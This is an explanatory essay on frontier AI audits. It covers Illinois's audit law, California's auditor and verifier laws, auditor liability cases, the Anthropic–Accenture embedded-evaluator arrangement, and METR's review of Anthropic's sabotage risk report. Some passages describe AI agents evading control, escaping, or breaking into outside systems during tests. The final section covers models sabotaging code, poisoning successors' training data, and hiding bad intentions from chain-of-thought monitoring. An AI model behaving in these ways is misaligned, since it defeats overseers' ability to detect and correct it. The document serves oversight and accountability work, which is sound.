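Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It requires audits only of "large frontier developers", which train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an equally capable model and $400 million in revenue would not need an audit. Business groups objected to California's threshold for a similar reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small companies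 can build powerful models.

The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
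- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

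The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model for 1,000 unrelated thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths and probably far less than $1 billion in damage. But the definition concerns foreseeable risk, so a framework must still address agents that might escape and cause more harm. Developers must also explain how they manage the risks of using models internally, including models that get around oversight. Illinois goes further here than the EU Code's rules on outside evaluation.

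### What the auditor must examine and publish

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which sets out the duties on safety frameworks, model reports and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection have their own sections, so the audit doesn't have to cover them fully. A safety framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessments, the security of model weights and internal governance.

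Developers must have a compliant framework from 1 January 2028, the day the audit duty begins, so an auditor who started that day would have almost no conduct under the framework to examine. Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" and describes and explains any material deviations. The auditor also recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also include the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

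The Act does not specify whether audits must give reasonable or limited assurance. It requires them to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which in the United States usually refers to standards for auditing financial statements. Those audits give reasonable assurance, the higher level, so legislators probably intended that level here. Until someone settles which level applies, two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both report substantial compliance.

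The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with too few records for another auditor to check the conclusion.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, though it must generally describe and justify them.

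A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, whereas the EU's 3% maximum would be $15 million. A bad audit report is not itself a violation and doesn't stop the developer from releasing models, but it may help the attorney general decide what to investigate.

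The law could also change before the first audit. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the California and New York laws could be vulnerable. Illinois's law requires more of developers, so it may be at least as vulnerable. Illinois will let developers follow a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

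### A test that the developer writes for itself

Auditors usually presume that criteria set by law are suitable. That presumption is hard to apply in Illinois, because the law lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer write most of the commitments. A developer with vague or modest commitments can therefore pass the audit easily.

Two real clauses on outside advice show the problem. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, give as an example of a commitment "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report". An auditor could test it as follows:

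1. Use computing records to list the models trained during the year, and identify those for which the framework required a capabilities report.
2. Obtain each report and the requests for feedback on it.
3. Contact the outside experts directly to confirm that they received the report.
4. Record a deviation wherever staff did not ask both someone inside the company and someone outside it.

Two auditors would probably reach the same result, but the clause, as quoted, is weak. The developer could send the report to one friendly professor after releasing the model, ignore the reply and still comply.

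The other clause comes from Anthropic's 2025 framework. In the passage that Homewood and colleagues quote, the company writes that it "may also solicit external expert input prior to making final decisions" on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. The auditor could do the following:

1. List the final decisions made during the year.
2. Look for correspondence with outside experts before each one.
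3. Report how often the company consulted them, for instance before two decisions out of five.
4. Give no conclusion on compliance, because the company would have complied even if it had consulted nobody.

Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such optional clauses with commitments that take effect under stated conditions. For example, a developer might promise that if a model scores within ten points of a danger threshold, two outside experts will see the results before anyone decides whether to release it.

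Another remedy is to translate the framework into controls before the review. Homewood and colleagues give sample controls for keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release, including two named people to monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of the threat model. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls. This makes the review more consistent, but the company, or a firm it hires, decides which controls to use. The monitors could also attend every meeting and still miss a serious error in the safety case.

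The penalties could also lead developers to write vaguer frameworks. If Larkfield, the invented developer, were subject to the Illinois law, its promise to ask 100 questions before each release would expose it to a penalty for the model it tested three weeks late. The attorney general would have a much weaker case if Larkfield had promised only to "test responsibly".

The Act contains some safeguards against this. Developers must publish any material change to a framework within 30 days and justify it, so outsiders would notice if Larkfield withdrew its specific promise. When assessing internal controls, the auditor could also criticise weak procedures that the framework allows. But neither safeguard helps much if the framework is vague from the start. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) that would address the problem directly by setting minimum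 standards for large developers' frameworks.

### Proposals for who reviews and what they see

Homewood and colleagues wrote about voluntary reviews, which Anthropic and the technology company G42 had already committed to commissioning by May 2025. They separate compliance reviews, which ask whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which ask whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. Their ratings of possible reviewers show why one firm may not be enough:

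| Reviewer | AI expertise | Compliance review expertise | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could start with one of the Big Four accounting firms and add an evaluation firm or other specialists as subcontractors for a more thorough review. Illinois seems to allow this, since it requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. However, an evaluator that had already tested the developer's models might be reviewing its own work. Homewood and colleagues also warn that reviewers who sell other services to the company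 may be too lenient.

An auditor could learn something different about Larkfield from each of four tiers of evidence. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, could show that Larkfield has a release committee. Procedural evidence, such as approval emails, could show that the committee approved the March model. Operational evidence, such as staff interviews, could show whether the members had read the test results. Technical evidence, such as system logs, could confirm that the tests ran.

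A company that wanted the cheapest review could limit it to structural evidence, but the auditor would learn little about what staff did. Giving auditors more access creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend tracking which files reviewers open and using secure reading rooms, much as Illinois allows.

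Their options for disclosure range from complete secrecy to a detailed report with planned improvements. Even in their "comprehensive" approach, the company would publish only a summary and share fuller results privately with customers, industry bodies and government. Illinois requires more openness because the public gets the report itself, though with redactions.

Illinois is less strict than the comprehensive approach about what happens after a bad result. Under the comprehensive approach, the company would commit in advance to delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complied in key areas. This would give managers a strong reason to fix problems, but also a reason to settle for quick, inadequate fixes.

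### Whether internal audit must come first

Internal auditors are employees who check the work of other teams, ideally with enough independence to report unwelcome findings to the board. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could review itself internally first, to find and fix problems before paying outsiders. Internal reviewers may also understand the company better than outsiders do.

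One could also argue that internal audit must come before external audit. An outside auditor relies on records of which models exist, who may approve their release and which tests staff ran. If nobody inside the company has kept or checked those records, the auditor may spend most of the engagement reconstructing them and still have too little evidence for a conclusion.

But missing records would be an important finding. If the law required outside audits only after a developer had a working internal audit team, a developer could also postpone scrutiny by not setting one up. And internal auditors can't replace outsiders, because they depend on the company for their jobs. Illinois's approach seems reasonable because it requires internal governance practices but makes the outside audit due in 2028 whether or not the developer has an internal audit team.

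### Failures that the audits could find or miss

Testing a model can't show that staff skipped an earlier test. An auditor can find this by starting with the computing records and checking them against the test logs, which cover only the models that staff tested.

An auditor could also find that Larkfield's chief executive released a model despite the safety team's recommendation to delay it. This is a violation if the framework gives the committee the final say. If the chief executive has the final say, Larkfield has complied, but the auditor could still question whether the safety staff have enough authority, because the Act requires an assessment of how the company empowers its senior personnel.

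Auditors can also find evidence that a developer failed to check a model's safety before using it internally. For example, access logs might show that 300 engineers used a new model for a month before anyone assessed it. The Act requires frameworks to describe how developers review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define "extensively". Larkfield could make its compliance easy to audit by promising to finish the review before more than 20 employees get access.

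The audits would probably miss design flaws in a test that staff carried out as promised, such as Larkfield's original biology test. An annual audit could also come too late to stop a problem that develops within weeks, as the one at OpenAI did.

Auditors also depend on what employees tell them. Homewood and colleagues note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers, but may also stay silent for fear of retaliation or legal trouble. Evidence that a company knew about a danger and did nothing could help establish negligence in court. This fear would be reasonable in Illinois, because the attorney general receives the redacted report and can sue over the violations it describes. A rule like the one that keeps NTSB reports out of damages lawsuits might encourage employees to speak openly, but if it also applied to the attorney general, the state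 would lose some of its best evidence.

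## California's rules for AI auditors: independence, liability and standard of care

Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year but has few rules on who may do the work, whereas California has begun by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate specialists in AI risk as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone or defines what an auditor or evaluator owes to people who suffer harm after a mistaken report. Courts would have to decide that under negligence law, including a long line of cases against accountants.

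### The register of AI auditors

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checked whether Larkfield had followed a safety framework that California requires would have to register. An evaluator who only measured what Larkfield's model could do probably wouldn't, because a model's ability is not an internal control.

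To register, applicants pay a fee, list any certifications they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words and submit a standard operating procedure. They must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, but they don't have to pass an exam or hold a particular qualification.

The law is stricter about the audits themselves. An auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though an ordinary audit fee does not count. It may not audit its own work, and no one may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility for its subject as the client's employee. The rule on auditors taking jobs with clients is weak. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited, but the final law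 forbids them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

The auditor gives the client a signed report with the results, the evidence for them, and any gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, which would help another practitioner check the conclusion. Unlike Illinois, California does not require the client to publish the report.

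If an auditor breaks these rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law sets no fines of its own. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

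### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 is closer to capability evaluation. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. It defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. A nonprofit that only tests models might therefore qualify, but the agency will have to clarify the definition.

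The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and whether its operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation over problems such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation, false statements and cybersecurity lapses.

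Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but the report doesn't have to include its findings about any model. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have had a state commission write minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for systems that went substantially beyond it. Under the final law, the agency's main role is to decide who counts as an expert, so two designated experts could test the same model in very different ways.

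The final law dropped the bill's legal protection for verified developers. The 2025 version would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "powerful affirmative defense". The final law has only a rule of evidence, under which an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer could use a good audit to show that it was careful, and a victim could use a bad one to show that the developer knew about a problem.

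Without the protection, developers have less reason to hire an IVO. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September, pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR. The accord may create some demand for IVOs, but it doesn't require the companies to choose an auditor or evaluator that California has designated.

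### The governor's expert group

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them faster and convene experts on how to strengthen them, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). On 18 November, the four experts recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a rule would cover models that a developer uses only internally, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

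The group wants California to license IVOs and to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical competence, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The group also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies rather than let companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that evaluators were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

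Other recommendations would let officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, allow limits on the use of AI to design AI, and cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators could not introduce bills based on these proposals until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation.

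### Who can sue a financial auditor

A company that hires an auditor can sue it for breach of contract or for negligence. Lenders, investors and other outsiders find this much harder, even if they lost money because they believed the audited accounts.

The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. The firm supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders. Ultramares relied on one of the copies when it lent Stern money, and lost the money when Stern collapsed.

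The court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that allowing it would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A single oversight could lead to claims from people the auditor had never heard of, for sums far beyond the fee. But the court allowed Ultramares to pursue a fraud claim, because auditors who certify something as true without genuinely believing it may be liable even to strangers.

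The House of Lords took a similar view for England in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity and then took it over, relying on accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. It claimed they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The judges held that even if the auditors had been careless, they owed Caparo no duty of care as an investor. The law required the audit so that shareholders as a group could supervise the company's managers, but Caparo had used it to decide what to buy. For a duty of care to exist, the harm must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough, and imposing a duty must be fair, just and reasonable.

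In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Outsiders can sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular transaction. This could apply when the auditor knows that a bank has asked for audited accounts before making a specific loan.

All these cases were about lost money. The law is usually more generous to people who suffer physical injury, and this matters greatly for AI.

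### A clean test report and an injured patient

Suppose Larkfield hires Harrow, a fictional evaluator, to test a new model for three days before release. Harrow reports that it "found no dangerous cyber capability", and Larkfield releases the model. Two months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Staff lose access to the records, and a patient receives the wrong dose of a drug and suffers permanent injury. The hospital spends $4 million on repairs, and a lender that had read the report loses $10 million when Larkfield fails.

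The lender is in much the same position as Ultramares. In California it would have to show that Harrow meant the report to influence that particular loan. The hospital's claim for its repair costs would probably fail too, unless Harrow had written the report for customers such as the hospital.

The patient has a better chance. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman said she had slipped and hurt herself in shoes that carried Good Housekeeping magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher, which had neither made nor sold the shoes, for carelessly endorsing them. In a comparable English case, *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a crash.

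Unlike the buyer of the shoes, the patient had never seen the report. But American courts can also hold people liable to an injured stranger if they carelessly carry out a safety task for somebody else and, for instance, the harm happened because the client relied on their work. The patient would argue that Larkfield released the model because of Harrow's report.

Harrow would reply that it had agreed to run some tests, not to keep the public safe. *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998) would support that argument. Dow Chemical had researched the toxicity of silicones long before women sued over silicone breast implants made by a related company, Dow Corning. California's supreme court held that this limited research did not make Dow Chemical responsible for the safety of the implants. Harrow's position is weaker than Dow Chemical's, because it tested the finished model shortly before release and knew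 why Larkfield wanted the results. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer and follows its decisions, might be even more exposed to liability.

No court seems to have decided yet what an AI evaluator owes to third parties. Fairness could also weigh against holding an evaluator liable to the patient, because a small nonprofit might stop testing models if one mistake could bankrupt it.

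#### Competent work without settled methods

If Harrow owed the patient a duty, the patient would still have to show that Harrow's work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent evaluator. The bad outcome alone would not prove this, since even a careful test can miss a capability.

This question is easier for accountants because they have written professional standards. An expert witness can compare a financial auditor's records with those standards, as Germany's regulator did with EY's work on Wirecard. If Larkfield's compliance auditor had signed a clean opinion without opening the test logs, few experts would defend that opinion. Evaluators have much less written guidance. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

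The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, including the evaluator's independence, access and openness about its methods. An evaluator that claimed to follow AEF-1 but violated it would have difficulty defending itself in court. But an evaluator could meet those conditions and still write poor prompts or misread its results, so compliance is better evidence that an evaluation was done under fair conditions than that it was done skillfully.

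The American accountants' code of conduct, which AB 1405 applies to licensed accountants who audit AI, requires competence and "due care". The same requirements would suit evaluators, but their meaning is fairly definite for accountants because the profession also has detailed technical standards and decades of disciplinary cases. A new code for evaluators would start without either. The agency can adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, but only a small part of evaluators' work is likely to fall under the register.

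Courts can still judge the more obvious failures without an agreed method. An expert might ask whether Harrow:

- tested a version of the model that did not refuse requests;
- read the records of failed attempts to see whether a broken tool had caused the failure;
- checked whether the score was still rising when the computing budget ran out;
- disclosed that it had only three days.

Each step has appeared in published evaluations or guidance, so Harrow could hardly claim that nobody had thought of it. It would be much harder to show that Harrow was negligent for missing a new prompting technique that another team discovered a month later.

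Following common practice might not fully protect Harrow either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios, but the judges thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts usually give more weight to custom when they judge professionals, such as doctors. Evaluators would probably want the same treatment, but a custom that formed under developers' tight deadlines deserves less deference.

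#### Causation and disclaimers

The patient also has to prove that better testing would probably have prevented the injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent test had a 70% chance of finding the capability. Larkfield then had a 60% chance of adding safeguards before release, and the safeguards had an 80% chance of stopping the criminals. The chance that a competent test would have prevented the attack is:

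> 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336, or about 34%

The patient would not meet the usual standard of more likely than not, even though each step was likely on its own. The chance would be lower still if the criminals could have switched to another model. But if Larkfield had committed in its framework to withholding any model with this capability, the 60% might rise to 95% and the total to about 53%. A specific promise by the developer could therefore make the evaluator easier to sue.

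Harrow's contract would probably cap what Larkfield could claim from Harrow, perhaps at the amount of the fee. The cap would not bind the patient, who never agreed to it. UK auditors commonly add a paragraph to their reports denying responsibility to anyone except the company's shareholders, and Harrow could include something similar. This might defeat a claim by a lender who read the report. It would be more useful against an injured stranger as evidence of how limited Harrow's task was.

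The wording of the result matters more. Harrow's statement that "we found no dangerous capability in three days, using these tools" may be true even if the model is dangerous, but if Harrow said "the model has no dangerous capability", it would be claiming far more than it could know. If Harrow made that second claim and nobody there genuinely believed it, Cardozo's reasoning about fraud might apply, and a disclaimer would be unlikely to help.

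### Accenture and the rules after Enron

Professional standards must also address evaluators who have other business with the developer. The most famous example in accountancy is Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) presents Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud at Enron as a warning for AI assessors. It also lists equity stakes, bonuses and the hope of a future job as threats to independence.

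After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It banned auditors of listed companies from selling the same clients several other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems, and required the client's audit committee to approve most of the rest in advance. The committee, made up of independent directors, also hires the auditor and sets its pay. The partner in charge must leave the engagement after five years. If a client's new chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit in the previous year, the firm cannot audit that client.

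In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm but separated from it before Enron collapsed.) According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

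Accenture and Anthropic were already close business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group in December 2025, with a dedicated practice for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Accenture earns money by helping other companies use the models it evaluates, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales.

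SEC rules would almost certainly bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic's accounts if Anthropic were a listed company. Auditors may not have a direct business relationship with an audit client, except as an ordinary customer or as a provider of professional services to it. Accenture could therefore use Claude in its offices but could not run a joint business group with Anthropic. In 2004, an SEC administrative judge banned EY from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because it had been in business with PeopleSoft, a software company whose accounts it audited. EY's consultants had earned large fees by installing PeopleSoft's software for customers, and Accenture's consultants similarly help clients use Claude.

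The outcome under AB 1405 would be less clear, because it would depend on whether the relationship could reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's independence. The law would also apply only to covered audits from 2029. More than 100 AI researchers called for a stricter test in a public letter they signed on the day of the announcement. They asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition.

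The companies have a reasonable case too. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it test the models, and few organisations could supply a large team quickly. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that governments or a pooled fund should provide the money in the long term. It also says that independent evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for safety. Anthropic will also work with other evaluators, and Accenture with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, was in talks to take part at its own expense.

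Accenture as a whole is also too big to depend on Anthropic's fees. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small evaluator might get half its income from one developer. But Enron's fees were also less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and they still mattered to the partners and the office that earned them. Anthropic's fees could matter in the same way to the Accenture staff whose careers depend on selling Claude services.

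Accenture's conflict of interest matters most when it reports finding no dangerous capability, because readers have to trust that it tried hard, and a lack of effort is difficult to see from outside. When it does report one, they have little reason to suspect that it went easy on Anthropic. A second evaluator with no business tied to Claude would therefore help most by repeating a sample of the tests that found nothing.

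### Licensed verifiers and the credit rating agencies

The idea of licensing private verifiers predates SB 813. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving them. The approach is attractive because governments struggle to hire enough technical experts or to update detailed rules as fast as AI changes. Hadfield was later one of the governor's four experts.

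Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, sponsored SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has argued that independent verifiers could protect technical facts from political decisions. In Fathom's version, developers who volunteered for verification would receive some protection from lawsuits.

Scholl thinks the verifiers would behave like the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could take their business to a rival if an agency refused to give the top rating. The agencies had government recognition, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten them. AI customers may not demand strict verification either, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Scholl adds that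 Fathom's verifiers, unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulators, could not impose meaningful penalties short of giving up a paying client.

State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard from evaluators who feel they must be careful so that companies "let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits with bond ratings and wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says companies tend to do only the minimum when the law requires an assessment, a problem that better funding would not solve.

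If the state assigned evaluators, as the governor's experts suggested, developers could not shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. But the state could keep some competition by assigning more work to the verifiers that detect the most hazards. It might test them regularly on models with deliberately hidden abilities. These tests would cost money, but they would give the licensing authority evidence about verifiers that it could act on before a disaster.

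SB 813 as enacted keeps the designated verifiers from the earlier plans but drops the outcome standards and the legal reward. This makes Scholl's criticism less urgent, because a lenient verifier can't protect its client from a lawsuit. It also means the law may have little effect unless the legislature makes verification compulsory.

### Safe harbours and the liability gap

The 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. Its supporters could argue that it would bring in companies that might otherwise avoid the system. But it might leave victims with nobody to sue. In the Larkfield case, the patient would have to overcome the presumption that Larkfield was careful, while Harrow could argue that it owed the patient no duty. The patient would have to win one of these arguments or bear the loss,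 despite being the least able to prevent it.

In 2024, more than 200 independent researchers signed an open letter asking companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google for a different kind of safe harbour, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. They feared that a company might ban their accounts or take legal action if they tested its models without permission. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop later that year where speakers made the same request and pointed out that software security researchers already had such protections.

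A law could protect testers from the developer and still give victims a remedy. For example, it could stop Larkfield from suing or banning a researcher who tested its model in good faith, while letting an injured patient sue an evaluator for a careless report. The protection should probably not cover harm that the tests themselves do to outsiders, since agents under test have already broken into other companies' systems.

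Complete immunity for evaluators would be hard to justify, since someone who can't be sued has less reason to spend another week checking a negative result. Unlimited liability could be worse, because cautious nonprofits might leave and only companies with large legal departments would remain. One compromise would require licensed evaluators to carry insurance, cap their liability for ordinary carelessness, and remove the cap for recklessness or dishonesty. The developer would remain liable for the rest, which seems fair because it chose to release the model and earns most of the profit. Insurers would then have a financial interest in how competent testing is defined, and might ask for clearer standards than those in AB 1405.

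## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports: assessing a safety case

Since 2025, Anthropic has been trying a form of outside review that comes from older industries. The company writes what engineers call a safety case, a document explaining why it thinks its models are safe enough, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, looks for weaknesses in the reasoning.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument. A safety case breaks a top claim down into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with evidence, and gives the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

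Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, claims that its model knows less about dangerous pathogens than a typical virologist. It cites the model's score on its original biology test as evidence and argues that the score reflects the model's ability. A compliance auditor could confirm that staff ran the test, and an evaluator could repeat it with refusals removed. Someone assessing the safety case would ask whether the score supports the claim, and might notice from the paperwork alone that Larkfield had counted refusals as wrong answers.

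In British defence projects, contractors normally have to produce a safety case for equipment such as aircraft. On riskier projects, an independent safety auditor checks whether the team followed its safety plan and whether the resulting evidence is valid and fit for purpose. The role therefore includes a compliance audit and a technical judgement.

Nuclear operators in Britain normally have staff outside the project team assess a safety case before the company relies on it. The government's Office for Nuclear Regulation can then do its own assessment, and the operator needs the regulator's permission for the most important steps. Anthropic's arrangement includes similar internal assessors and an outside expert, but no regulator has to approve the safety case before Anthropic can go ahead.

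### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government appointed to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

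BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. But the people working on it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete.

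Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the defence company acting as the project's independent adviser, had supported the work without properly reading BAE's reports. He also wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger instead of trying to demonstrate safety.

### The first review, of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

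Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

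METR started its review on 20 August 2025. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. It could also question Anthropic's staff.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Another item was whether training had penalized the models for writing down bad intentions in their chain of thought. A model trained this way may learn to stop writing about such intentions without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible,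 and revised parts of its report. An auditor who only collected a signed statement from Anthropic would have recorded the first answer.

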